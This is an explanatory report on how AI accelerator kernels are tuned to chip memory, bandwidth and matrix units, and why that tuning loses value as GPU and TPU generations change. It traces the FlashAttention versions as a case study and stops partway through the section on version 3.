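# Hardware turnover and the short life of low-level performance optimizations in AI

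## What is a kernel, and what does it mean to tune one for a chip?

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs) for this purpose, and Google designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs). A model runs as a long series of operations, and most of the work is multiplying large matrices. For each operation, the chip runs a small program called a kernel.

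Two kernels can compute the same matrix product and differ in speed by a factor of ten or a hundred, depending on how well each fits the chip it runs on. Tuning a kernel means fitting it to the size of the chip's memories, the speed at which data moves between them, and the matrix sizes its arithmetic units accept. Chip makers now release a new generation every year or two, and some of the tuning for the old chip then loses its value. Now that AI systems write kernels too, whether faster kernels add up to faster AI progress depends on how much of this tuning remains useful on new chips.

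### Inside an accelerator

AMD's MI455X is a useful example because XPU.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* describes its layout in some detail. The chip has eight pieces of silicon for computing, each with 32 working processors, for a total of 256. (AMD calls these workgroup processors, and Nvidia's equivalents are streaming multiprocessors.) Each processor runs many threads at once, in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. Ordinary arithmetic units handle operations such as additions and exponentials, one number per thread. Separate units multiply whole small matrices at a time. Nvidia calls its version tensor cores, and most of an Nvidia chip's advertised speed comes from them, so a kernel that leaves them idle is slow even if the rest of it is well written.

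Data reaches those units through several levels of memory, which get larger and slower with distance. Registers sit beside the arithmetic units and hold the numbers a thread is working on. Shared memory is the next level, with 384 kB per processor on the MI455X, and the kernel manages its contents. Each group of four compute dies also has a 96 MB cache, which the hardware fills automatically. Main memory is 432 GB, in stacks next to the processors, and delivers 23.3 terabytes per second. At that rate, the matrix units can do about 860 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 4-bit number. A kernel that fetched new numbers from main memory for every operation would therefore leave the chip idle nearly all the time.

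TPUs have the same kinds of parts as GPUs, but in quite different proportions. According to Google Cloud, the TPU v6e, also called Trillium, has a single large processor that contains two matrix units of 256 by 256 cells. (Google calls the whole processor a "TensorCore", which is easy to confuse with Nvidia's term for a much smaller unit.) Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* explains that data in these matrix units flows through thousands of arithmetic units, and the results add up along the way without a trip back to memory at each step. The memory on the chip is also far larger than a GPU processor's. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives 128 MB for the TPU 8t, Google's new training chip, and 384 MB for the TPU 8i, its new chip for running finished models.

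### Algorithm and schedule

Most people who build models never write a kernel. They write in a framework such as PyTorch, and for each operation the framework either picks a kernel from a library or has a compiler generate one. Specialists write the library kernels in languages such as Nvidia's CUDA and Google's Pallas, a Python-based language for TPUs. When a kernel starts on a GPU, the chip assigns each processor a share of the output to compute. The processor fetches the inputs it needs, does the arithmetic and writes the results to main memory.

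In the product C = A × B of two n × n matrices, entry (i, j) of C is the sum, over k, of A's entry (i, k) times B's entry (k, j). This algorithm requires n multiplications and about n additions for each of the n² entries, or about 2n³ operations in total. It doesn't specify which processor computes which entries, in what order, or where the numbers are stored during the computation. Those choices make up the schedule. Changing the schedule doesn't change the result, except for small rounding differences when the terms are added in a different order.

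An easy but bad schedule is to fetch the matching row of A and column of B from main memory for every entry of C. With n = 16,384 and 4-bit numbers, this moves 4.4 terabytes of data. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, has a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second and a peak speed of 50 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, according to XPU.pub (one PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second). Fetching the data would take 0.2 seconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.18 milliseconds, less than a thousandth as long.

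The remedy is to work in tiles, blocks of a matrix that the kernel loads and processes at one time:

```
for each T × T tile (i, j) of C:         # one tile per processor
    acc = 0                              # running total, stays on the chip
    for each k:
        load tile (i, k) of A into shared memory
        load tile (k, j) of B into shared memory
        acc = acc + A_tile × B_tile      # done by the matrix units
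    write acc to tile (i, j) of C
```

Once a tile of A is in shared memory, the kernel uses each number in it to compute T entries of C before discarding it, so traffic from main memory falls by a factor of T. With T = 128, the 4.4 terabytes shrink to 34 gigabytes. Fetching them takes 1.6 milliseconds on Rubin, still about nine times longer than the arithmetic.

Tiles can't be made large enough to keep memory traffic from limiting speed. T would have to be about 1,140, and the running total for one such tile would take up about 5 MB at four bytes per entry, more than any GPU processor can hold. Programmers therefore look for reuse across processors as well. If neighboring processors work on neighboring tiles at about the same time, they need many of the same blocks of A and B, and the cache can serve most of their requests without going to main memory. This makes the order in which the kernel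 visits the tiles part of the schedule. A good schedule also loads the next tile while the matrix units are still working on the current one, but this takes a second buffer in shared memory, which leaves less room for large tiles.

These choices compete for the same few hundred kilobytes, and a well-tuned kernel uses every register. MLC's *Flash Attention 4*, a tutorial chapter, describes a kernel for Nvidia's Blackwell generation that computes attention, the operation with which a language model relates each word of a text to the others. The kernel has 512 threads in four groups of 128. Two groups do the heavy calculation and get 200 registers per thread. A third, which corrects intermediate results, gets 64 per thread, and the last, which mostly issues instructions for loading and multiplying, gets 48. Together they use all 65,536 registers allotted to the kernel. The numbers 200, 64 and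 48 were chosen to fit the chip and don't follow from the mathematics of attention.

### How fast a kernel can be

Before tuning anything, an engineer wants to know the best speed the chip allows. Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published a simple way to estimate it in 2009, the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

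"Operations per byte" is the number of arithmetic operations the kernel does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. Memory bandwidth limits the kernel's speed when this number is low, and the matrix units limit it when the number is high. The crossover is the chip's peak speed divided by its bandwidth, which for Rubin is (50 × 10¹⁵) / (22 × 10¹²), or about 2,270 operations per byte.

When a language model writes text for a single user, it multiplies its weight matrices by one vector for each new token (a word or part of one). Each weight occupies half a byte in 4-bit format and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the kernel does 4 operations per byte. The roofline limit is therefore 22 × 10¹² × 4, or 88 trillion operations per second, which is less than 0.2 percent of Rubin's peak. A matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 weights takes 6.1 microseconds to fetch and about 0.01 microseconds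 to multiply. No schedule can raise this limit. Throughput can exceed it only if the kernel moves fewer bytes, for example by using a more compact number format, or does more work with each byte.

Multiplying two full matrices of that size takes 2 × 16,384³ operations, about 8.8 trillion. If the kernel reads each 4-bit input once and writes each output once as a 16-bit number, it moves 805 million bytes, which works out to about 10,900 operations per byte. At that ratio, memory bandwidth would permit 240 PFLOPS, so the chip's peak of 50 PFLOPS is the limit. The multiplication therefore takes at least 176 microseconds, and the memory traffic takes about 37 microseconds of that time while the arithmetic runs.

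The figure of 10,900 operations per byte is a best case. The tiled schedule with T = 128 does the same 8.8 trillion operations, but if every tile comes from main memory, it does only 256 operations per byte, and the roofline gives 5.6 PFLOPS. The schedule with no reuse does 2 operations per byte. A large part of tuning a matrix multiplication is raising this ratio past the crossover and then keeping the matrix units supplied with data.

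Many real operations fall between these extremes. Software that serves a language model to the public usually collects requests from many users and multiplies the weights by all of their vectors together, so it fetches the weights only once for the whole batch. With 400 requests and the same matrix, the count rises to about 1,430 operations per byte. At that ratio, arithmetic sets the limit on AMD's MI355X, a 2025 chip with 10.1 PFLOPS and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Memory still sets the limit on Rubin, so tuning the same operation is a different problem on each chip.

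### Utilization

Utilization is the arithmetic speed a program achieves, as a fraction of the chip's stated peak. For a single kernel, that speed is the number of operations divided by the running time. If the large multiplication above took 220 microseconds on Rubin, it would run at 40 PFLOPS, a utilization of 80 percent. The matrix-times-vector kernel could never exceed 0.2 percent, so low utilization does not prove that a kernel is poorly tuned. When memory sets the limit, the fair comparison is with the roofline.

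For a whole training run the usual calculation starts from the model. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token of text: 2 to compute the prediction and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives

utilization = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

The result is usually well below what the best kernels reach. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest model, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Part of the difference comes from the many small operations between matrix multiplications, which move a lot of data but do little arithmetic. Chips also spend time exchanging results or sit idle until slower ones finish. Over weeks, a run loses more time to hardware resets and saving its state. Google Cloud calls the remaining productive time "goodput".

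A kernel's utilization and speedup can be higher than those of the training run that uses it, which matters when judging claims about faster kernels. Suppose that matrix multiplications take 60 percent of the time in each training step and run at 80 percent utilization, while everything else adds almost nothing to the operation count. The whole run then has a utilization of 48 percent. Making the matrix kernels 10 percent faster speeds up the run by a little under 6 percent.

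A utilization figure also depends on which peak speed is the denominator. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones, so the same achieved speed can count as 40 percent or 20 percent utilization. Some makers also publish a doubled peak for structured sparsity, in which two of every four values in a matrix are zero and the hardware skips them. Few large models use this technique, and measuring against that peak halves the utilization figure.

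### The pace of new chips

Customers may not be able to use a new chip until long after it is announced. In January 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced that Vera Rubin (the platform that combines Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera processors) was in production. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* notes that he announced it again in March and once more at the Computex trade show. By 17 November, Nvidia had reported that its Vera Rubin racks had shipped. These were more than samples, since Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts the platform's first quarter of sales at $20 billion.

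AMD was at a similar point. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts the MI455X had begun shipping in volume in the third quarter of 2026. Su named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle among the lead customers. Google was later to market. It presented the TPU 8t and 8i in April, and *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more on 9 November, bringing the year's total to four new TPU systems. But in mid-November Google Cloud still listed all four as "coming soon", and only the two previous generations, Trillium and Ironwood, were generally available. Google may have begun using the new chips itself earlier.

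The table below lists each chip's peak speed, as stated by its maker, in the narrowest floating-point format for which the maker gives one. It excludes the doubled figures for sparsity. Ironwood's speed is Google's total for a pod, 42.5 million trillion operations per second, divided by the pod's 9,216 chips.

| Chip | First shipments or general availability | Peak speed, PFLOPS | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Crossover, operations per byte |
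|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (Ampere) | May 2020 | 0.31 (16-bit) | 1.6 | 200 |
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | October 2022 | 2.0 (8-bit) | 3.4 | 590 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | late 2024 | 9 (4-bit) | 8.0 | 1,130 |
| Nvidia Rubin | August–October 2026 | 50 (4-bit) | 22 | 2,270 |
| AMD MI300X | December 2023 | 2.6 (8-bit) | 5.3 | 490 |
| AMD MI355X | mid-2025 | 10.1 (4-bit) | 8.0 | 1,260 |
| AMD MI455X | July–September 2026 | 40.3 (4-bit) | 23.3 | 1,730 |
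| Google Trillium (TPU v6e) | December 2024 | 0.92 (16-bit) | 1.6 | 560 |
| Google Ironwood (seventh generation) | late 2025 | 4.6 (8-bit) | 7.4 | 620 |
| Google TPU 8t | announced April 2026, "coming soon" in November | 12.6 (4-bit) | 6.5 | 1,930 |
| Google TPU 8i | announced April 2026, "coming soon" in November | 10.1 (4-bit) | 8.6 | 1,170 |

Nvidia took 29 months to go from the A100 to the H100, about 26 months to go from the H100 to the B200, and less than two years to go from the B200 to Rubin. AMD's most recent move to a new generation took little more than a year. Older chips stay in use after new ones arrive, so a team that maintains kernels may have to support several generations from more than one maker at once.

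From the A100 to Rubin, peak speed rose about 160-fold and bandwidth only 14-fold. Part of that gap comes from the number formats, since a byte holds four times as many 4-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, but the need for reuse still grew. To keep its matrix units busy, an A100 must do about 400 operations for each number it fetches from main memory, and Rubin must do about 1,140. A schedule with just enough reuse for the A100 would leave Rubin's matrix units idle almost two thirds of the time.

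## Why does a tuned kernel slow down or stop working on the next chip?

A kernel tuned for one chip can fail to start on the next. More often it starts and gives the right answer, but runs slowly. It may also run as fast as before, or faster, but at lower utilization because the new chip's peak throughput has risen more than the kernel's speed. Fixing it can take a quick rebuild or a complete redesign, depending on what changed in the hardware.

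### Why a kernel can fail to start

Nvidia generally promises that new GPUs will run old programs. It gives every GPU a version number called the compute capability, which is 8.0 for the A100, 9.0 for the H100, 10.0 for the B200 and 10.7 for Rubin. A compiler can translate a kernel into machine code for one version, or into PTX, an intermediate language that isn't tied to any chip. When the program starts, the driver (the software that operates the GPU) translates PTX into machine code for the installed chip.

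Nvidia demonstrates the difference between PTX and machine code with a small program on a version 8.9 GPU. The program runs normally if it contains PTX for version 7.5, but if it contains only machine code for 7.5, the kernel never launches and the driver returns the error "No kernel image is available for execution on the device". The program doesn't check for errors, so it finishes normally except that the kernel's output is missing.

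Nvidia's promise of forward compatibility can only cover instructions that all later chips will have. Starting with Hopper, Nvidia excluded a small set of instructions from it, most of them for the tensor cores. Nvidia's *Compute Capabilities* calls them architecture-specific features and warns that they "may significantly change in future generations". To use them, a programmer must compile for a target whose name ends in "a", such as 90a for Hopper. The compiled code runs only on that compute capability, even if it is PTX. This leaves Nvidia free to redesign the tensor core, but code with the best access to one generation's tensor cores may not run on the next.

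Most developers never notice this restriction, because they call libraries that contain a suitable kernel for each chip. It affects people who write PTX by hand or build on CUTLASS, Nvidia's collection of templates for matrix kernels. They include many of the people who write the fastest kernels.

### From WGMMA to TCGEN05

Hopper's main matrix instruction, WGMMA, is one of these exceptions. Nvidia's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0*, the manual for PTX, lists 90a as its required target. A group of 128 threads issues the instruction together. The instruction multiplies a 64-row block of A by a block of B with up to 256 columns, and adds the product to a running total in the threads' registers. At full width, the total has 64 × 256 = 16,384 entries, which take up 128 registers per thread at four bytes per entry. Doubling the number of rows would require 256 registers per thread,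 but the hardware allows at most 255.

Blackwell has no WGMMA. Its replacement, TCGEN05, keeps the running total in a new place, the tensor memory. Each processor has 128 rows by 512 columns of it, with four bytes in each cell:

128 × 512 × 4 bytes = 262,144 bytes = 256 KB

One TCGEN05 multiplication can produce a tile of 128 by 256 entries, or 256 by 256 if two thread blocks work on it together. A 128 by 256 tile fills half of a processor's tensor memory, so a kernel can build up one tile while it empties another. Neither tile takes up registers during the multiplication.

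Porting a Hopper kernel requires changing which threads do what and when they wait for each other, as well as swapping one instruction for the other. The new kernel has to reserve tensor memory before using it, in a power of two of at least 32 columns, and release it before it ends. A single thread can start a multiplication and move on, so 128 threads no longer need to issue it together. But the ordinary arithmetic units can't work directly on tensor memory. To do anything else with the product, such as adding a constant to each column, the kernel first has to copy it into registers and wait for the copy to finish.

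FlashAttention-3, the leading attention kernel for Hopper, did not work on Blackwell because its source code uses an instruction that Blackwell lacks, according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*. Recompiling it could not help. Blackwell was also poorly documented. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, call the data-center version one of the largest changes to a GPU's internal design in a generation and note that no detailed white paper on it exists. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, spent months measuring the chip's behavior.

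FlexAttention, PyTorch's tool for researchers who want to try variants of attention, used kernels written in Triton, a higher-level language whose compiler chooses the matrix instructions. These kernels still ran on Blackwell, but slowly. When PyTorch added a version built on FlashAttention-4, it computed standard attention 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast on a Blackwell GB200. The Triton version had already run at only about 60 percent of FlashAttention-3's speed on Hopper, so the gap widened on Blackwell.

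Much simpler kernels can fall behind too. A scan computes the running sums of a long list of numbers, and memory bandwidth limits its speed. *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* reports that the previous scan in Nvidia's own library used at most about 50 percent of a Blackwell GPU's bandwidth, while a rewritten version reaches up to 92 percent. The new version uses the Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), a hardware unit for bulk copying, to overlap copying with arithmetic, and its threads spend less time waiting for each other. The old version still worked, so a user who only checked the results would have had no reason to replace it.

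### Tiles that no longer suit the chip

Even if every instruction survives, the best tile size and pipeline depth can change. (Pipeline depth is the number of pieces of data a kernel keeps in shared memory, so that some are on their way while it multiplies others.) Take a matrix multiplication with 16-bit inputs that produces 128 × 256 tiles of C and advances 64 positions along k at each step. For one step it needs a 128 × 64 piece of A, which takes up 16 KB, and a 64 × 256 piece of B, which takes up 32 KB. Using the limits in Nvidia's documentation, this many steps fit in shared memory:

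| Chip | Shared memory a thread block can use | Steps that fit, at 48 KB each | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 163 KB | 3 | 19 KB |
| H100 and B200 | 227 KB | 4 | 35 KB |
| Rubin | 327 KB | 6 | 39 KB |

A kernel that reserves room for the A100's three steps still runs on Rubin, but it leaves more than half of Rubin's shared memory empty. A kernel that reserves room for four steps can't start on an A100.

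How useful the extra depth is depends on how much data must be in flight at any moment, which is the memory bandwidth times the delay between requesting data and receiving it. Assume a delay of one microsecond, a round number for illustration. An H100 divides 3.4 terabytes per second among 132 processors, so each needs about 26 KB in flight to keep the memory busy. Rubin divides 22 terabytes per second among 224 processors, so each needs about 98 KB. A kernel that holds data for two steps, with 48 KB in use and 48 KB in flight, has more than enough in flight for the H100 but could draw only about half of Rubin's bandwidth.

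The number of processors matters as well. If C has 4,096 rows and columns, tiles of 128 × 256 divide it into 512 pieces. The H100's 132 processors finish them in four rounds and are busy 97 percent of the time. Rubin needs three rounds, but most of its processors are idle in the last one, so they are busy only 76 percent of the time on average. Tiles of 128 × 128 would raise that to 91 percent, but the kernel would get less use out of each number it loads, so smaller tiles aren't necessarily better.

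Rubin also changes the pace within each tile. Nvidia says the chip's tensor cores process twice as much data along the k dimension per clock cycle, so a multiplication that took four steps on Blackwell takes two. The delay in fetching data from main memory may not halve, so a schedule that loaded data just in time on Blackwell may load it too late on Rubin.

These are often the easiest problems to fix, since the tile size and pipeline depth may be only a few numbers in the source code. But other software sometimes depends on those numbers. FlexAttention can skip parts of the attention calculation that a user has ruled out, and it does so in blocks. The smallest block grew from 128 × 128 in the Triton version to 256 × 128 in the new Blackwell version, because the new kernel works on two tiles at a time. As PyTorch notes, software that serves language models often matches these blocks to the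 pages in which it stores earlier text, and the new kernel allows little choice of block size.

### New number formats

Old code can also run faster on a new chip while using a smaller share of the chip's peak speed. AMD's white paper on the CDNA 4 architecture lists a peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic of 2.61 PFLOPS for the MI325X and about 5 for its successor, the MI355X. The MI355X also introduced 6-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, with a peak of about 10 PFLOPS. An 8-bit kernel that reached 80 percent of the 8-bit peak on both chips would run nearly twice as fast on the MI355X, but at only about 40 percent of that chip's 4-bit peak.

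Nvidia's Blackwell tensor cores added support for 4-bit floating-point numbers, which Hopper's lack. Moving a kernel to this format changes its results as well as its schedule. Four bits can represent only 16 patterns, and the largest magnitude in Nvidia's format is 6. To cover a useful range, the format groups values into small blocks that share a scale factor, for example an 8-bit factor for every 16 values. The kernel must also fetch these factors, which adds an eighth to the traffic, and put them where the matrix units expect them. Somebody has to check that the model still gives good answers at this precision, and keep the old kernel if it doesn't.

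The best choice of format can change again a year later. On the MI355X, 6-bit arithmetic has the same peak speed as 4-bit, so a team could use the more precise format without losing arithmetic speed. AMD's specifications for the MI455X list 40.3 PFLOPS for 4-bit numbers and 20.1 for 6-bit ones. A well-ported 6-bit kernel could still double its speed on the new chip, but it would reach at most half of the chip's 4-bit peak.

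### The links between chips

Large models run on many accelerators, which have to exchange intermediate results. A good schedule overlaps the exchange with arithmetic, so the chip computes the next piece of the result while the previous one is being sent. This works only as long as the exchange takes no longer than the arithmetic.

Rubin's links to other GPUs carry 3,600 gigabytes per second, twice Blackwell's 1,800, but its peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic rose much more, from 9 to 50 PFLOPS. If an exchange of data on a B200 ran alongside arithmetic that took exactly as long, the exchange takes half as long on Rubin, but the arithmetic, at peak speed, takes less than a fifth as long. The exchange now lasts almost three times as long as the arithmetic. The code gives the same results and finishes sooner than it did on Blackwell, but the chip is idle most of the time unless a programmer finds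 a way to send less data or overlap the exchange with other work.

New hardware also offers better ways to coordinate data transfers between GPUs, but old code doesn't use them. On earlier GPUs, a kernel that sends data to another GPU needs additional messages to confirm that all of it has arrived. Nvidia says Rubin's "counted writes" let the receiving GPU track this more efficiently. CUDA 13.4 adds a new interface for moving data between GPUs, which Nvidia intends for developers of communication libraries. If they adopt it, programs that call their libraries can benefit without changes, but a kernel that contains its own communication code has to be modified.

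AMD built the MI355X for servers with eight GPUs, each directly linked to the other seven. The MI455X goes into Helios, a rack of 72 GPUs. When every GPU has to send data to every other, each now has 71 recipients instead of seven, so the best order and message size for eight GPUs are unlikely to be the best for 72.

### Does every generation force a rewrite?

It depends on whether the old kernel only has to run or has to run near the new peak. The four most recent steps for which the rules are clear look like this:

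| Step | What happens to tuned kernels from the older chip | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | They run if they include PTX, but don't use WGMMA | Rewrite the matrix kernels for full speed |
| H100 to B200 | Those that use WGMMA fail | Redesign around TCGEN05 and tensor memory |
| B200 to Rubin | They run if built for the whole family, and fail if built for the B200 alone | Rebuild, then retune |
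| MI355X to MI455X | Matrix instructions and the size of thread groups change | Rebuild everything, rewrite the most closely tuned kernels |

Old code can still run on a new generation of chips, and Rubin is the clearest example. With Blackwell, Nvidia introduced an option between compiling for all chips and compiling for one. A target that ends in "f" gives access to the features that a family of chips shares, and Nvidia guarantees those features on later members of the family. *Compute Capabilities* puts Rubin in the same family as the B200, so a Blackwell kernel compiled for the target 100f also runs on Rubin.

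That family includes TCGEN05 and tensor memory. A question on Nvidia's developer forum, *Does B200 / 5090 support tcgen05.ld.red ?*, quotes a newer edition of the PTX manual, which lists TCGEN05 for the 100f target "or higher in the same family". Triton's *NVIDIA Rubin*, the reference page for programming Rubin in Triton's low-level interface, has functions to reserve tensor memory and to start a TCGEN05 multiplication. It also lists the older type of matrix multiplication from Ampere. Nvidia has thus dropped WGMMA but kept the instruction it was meant to improve on, because the older instruction belongs to the set that Nvidia promised to keep.

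Many Blackwell kernels will nevertheless fail on Rubin at first. In its build instructions for CUTLASS, Nvidia tells developers to compile for the B200 with the "a" ending, and a kernel compiled that way runs on no other version. Recompiling for a different target is enough if the source code uses only family features, but a programmer must replace any part that relies on something only one chip has. For example, according to the PTX manual, only Blackwell Ultra, the version between the B200 and Rubin, has a 4-bit multiplication that covers 96 positions along k.

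The guarantee covers only whether a Blackwell kernel runs on Rubin, not how fast it runs. Rubin adds new variants of the old instructions. For example, *Add tcgen05.mma kind::ti16 for sm_107f + mxf4{nvf4} for sm_107a*, a change to the LLVM compiler that Durgadoss R approved in August 2026, includes a form of 4-bit TCGEN05 multiplication for Rubin only. An old kernel doesn't use this instruction or Rubin's shortcut for models that are split into many "expert" networks. The shortcut lets a kernel give the location of an expert's weights directly in the copy instruction, whereas a Blackwell kernel first has to update a description of the data in memory. So Blackwell code runs on Rubin, unlike Hopper's WGMMA code on Blackwell, but it probably needs more tuning to get close to the new chip's peak performance.

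A chip's generation name is a poor guide to which kernels it can run. Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips for desktop computers, such as the RTX 50 series, with compute capability 12.x. These chips have neither TCGEN05 nor tensor memory, as a reply in the forum thread *Dearest CUTLASS TEAM, When the hell are you going to properly fix* explains. A thread block on them can use only 99 KB of shared memory. A kernel written for data-center Blackwell is thus more likely to run on Rubin than on a desktop Blackwell chip.

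AMD's move to the MI455X disrupted old code much more. Nockert (2026), in *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves*, worked out the chip's design from compiler code shortly before the launch. Earlier chips in this line ran threads in groups of 64, and the MI455X runs them in groups of 32. Its WMMA matrix instructions replace the older MFMA family. Kernels can address 320 KB of shared memory, twice as much as on the MI355X. This memory is part of a 448 KB block that also serves as cache, and the programmer or the compiler can choose how to divide it. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* confirmed the new group size after the launch.

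The group size is easy to overlook, and a kernel that assumes the wrong one can produce wrong answers. Suppose a kernel adds up 64 numbers by giving one to each thread in a group of 64 and having the threads combine them in pairs. In a group of 32, the same code adds only half of the numbers. ServeTheHome notes that AMD supports emulation of the larger groups, which should let many such kernels work correctly, though perhaps more slowly.

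Programmers also have to replan how a kernel uses registers. On the older chips, a group could have 256 general registers per thread and another 256 that only the matrix units could use. The MI455X offers up to 1,024 per thread without that division, so programmers no longer need to split a kernel's data between two kinds of register. The total per group is still 128 KB, because the groups are half as large (512 × 64 × 4 bytes, or 1,024 × 32 × 4 bytes). Nockert expects that "a lot of kernels will have to be re-evaluated", but does not claim that all of them need a rewrite. Simple kernels in a high-level language may need only a rebuild.

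AMD broke with its own earlier designs and moved closer to Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis even calls the MI455X's instruction set a clone of Hopper's, and XPU.pub expects customers to find it easier to move their models from Nvidia's chips. A team with well-tuned Hopper kernels may therefore find some of its scheduling ideas more useful on the MI455X than on Blackwell, though it has to rewrite the code for either chip.

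## How was the attention kernel rewritten for each generation?

FlashAttention is a series of attention kernels that Tri Dao, now at Princeton University, and changing groups of co-authors have published since 2022. Its four versions cover three generations of Nvidia chips. Each version has a paper that explains its design and reports measured speeds, making this the best-documented case of programmers rewriting one kernel for new hardware. All four versions share the same central idea, but almost every other part of the design has changed at least once.

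### Attention and the running softmax

For each token of a text, a language model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Attention compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. With N tokens and vectors of length d (usually 64 or 128), the queries, keys and values form three N × d matrices, and the calculation is

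```
S = Q × Kᵀ          # N × N scores
P = softmax(S)      # each row becomes weights that add up to 1
O = P × V           # N × d output
```

The softmax replaces each score s in a row with eˢ, then divides each result by the sum of the results. A model repeats all this in every layer, for many "heads" that work independently.

Moving S and P to and from main memory limits the speed of a straightforward attention program. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each matrix has 67 million entries per head and takes up 134 MB in 16-bit numbers, while Q takes up 2 MB. The program writes S to memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes P, and reads P again for the last multiplication. These four transfers of N² two-byte numbers move 8N² bytes. The matrix arithmetic takes 4N²d operations, so the program does d/2 operations per byte. With d = 128, that is 64 operations per byte, but an A100 needs about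 200 to keep its tensor cores busy, so the program can't reach more than about a third of the chip's peak speed.

Working in tiles would avoid the traffic, but the softmax makes this difficult because it needs the sum and the largest score of a whole row. Programs subtract the largest score from all the others before computing exponentials, since e⁸⁹ is already too large for a 32-bit number. Milakov and Gimelshein, both at Nvidia, showed in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) how to get both values in a single pass, by keeping a running maximum and a running sum and rescaling the sum whenever a larger score appears. On its own, this made the softmax up to 1.3 times as fast on Nvidia's V100. They noted that merging the softmax with the layer before it should help further, but would be harder.

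Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, built an attention kernel around this trick. The kernel loads one tile of keys and values at a time and combines it with each tile of queries in turn. In the form that later versions use, it updates the results for a tile of queries with tile j of the keys and values as follows:

```
m_new = max(m, largest score in each row of S_j)
r = e^(m - m_new)          # shrinks the earlier results
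W = e^(S_j - m_new)        # this tile's weights, not yet divided
ℓ = r × ℓ + row sums of W
O = r × O + W × V_j
m = m_new
```

Here m is the running maximum of each row, ℓ the running sum, and O the output so far. After the last tile, the kernel divides O by ℓ. If a row's first tile has scores 1 and 2, then m = 2 and ℓ = e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368. If the next tile has scores 5 and 3, m rises to 5. The kernel multiplies the old sum by e⁻³, which gives 0.068, and adds 1 + e⁻² to get 1.203. Computing the sum from all four scores at once gives the same number.

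S and P now exist only one tile at a time and never go to main memory. On an A100, for a medium-sized GPT-2 model, Dao and colleagues cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Their kernel did 13 percent more arithmetic than the standard one because it recomputes the scores during the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust the parameters. Recomputing the scores is quicker than storing and fetching them. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can need asymptotically less traffic for every size of on-chip memory, so it isn't surprising that nobody has replaced the basic scheme.

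### Two versions for the A100

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that version 1 reached 30 to 50 percent of the A100's peak in the forward pass and 25 to 35 percent in the backward pass. A good matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90 percent on the same chip. Version 2 was an attempt to close that gap on the same hardware.

Some of the lost time went into non-matrix arithmetic. An A100 can do 312 trillion matrix operations per second but only 19.5 trillion non-matrix ones, so each non-matrix operation takes as long as 16 matrix operations. Version 1 divided the output by the running sum after every tile, while version 2 divides only once, at the end.

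Version 1 also distributed the work badly. It assigned each head to one processor, so many of the A100's 108 processors sat idle when a long text was processed with few heads. Version 2 divides the queries among processors as well. It swaps the two loops so that each processor keeps its queries and steps through the keys and values. Dao credits this idea to Phil Tillet's Triton version. Within each processor, version 1 split the keys and values among groups of threads, which then had to combine their partial results through shared memory. Version 2 splits the queries among the groups instead, so they don't need to combine results.

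These changes brought the forward pass to 230 TFLOPS (one TFLOPS is 10¹² operations per second), or 73 percent of the A100's peak. The A100 had been shipping for more than three years by then, and version 2 did not depend on any recent feature of the chip. The kernel was about twice as fast as before, but training a model with 2.7 billion parameters on texts of 8,000 tokens sped up by a factor of only 1.3, from 175 to 225 TFLOPS per GPU.

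Dao also ran version 2 unchanged on an H100. It reached up to 335 TFLOPS, more than on the A100 but only about a third of the new chip's peak. Dao expected that using the H100's new instructions would make it 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

### Version 3 and the H100

That forecast held up a year later, when *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reported a forward pass 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast as version 2 on the H100. The kernel reached up to 740 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, or 75 percent of the chip's peak.

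The new matrix instructions account for part of the gain, but the larger change was to the order of work. Version 2 goes through its steps one after another. On the H100, the tensor cores and the bulk-copy unit can both work in the background while threads do something else, so version 3 uses one group of threads only to fetch tiles and the others to compute.

On an H100, the kernel has to overlap the exponentials with the matrix arithmetic to keep the tensor cores busy. The chip can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials, about 256 times fewer. With a head dimension of 128, each attention score takes 512 matrix operations (256 in each of the two multiplications) and one exponential. The exponentials take half as long as the matrix arithmetic, so a kernel that alternated between the two would leave the tensor cores idle a third of the time.

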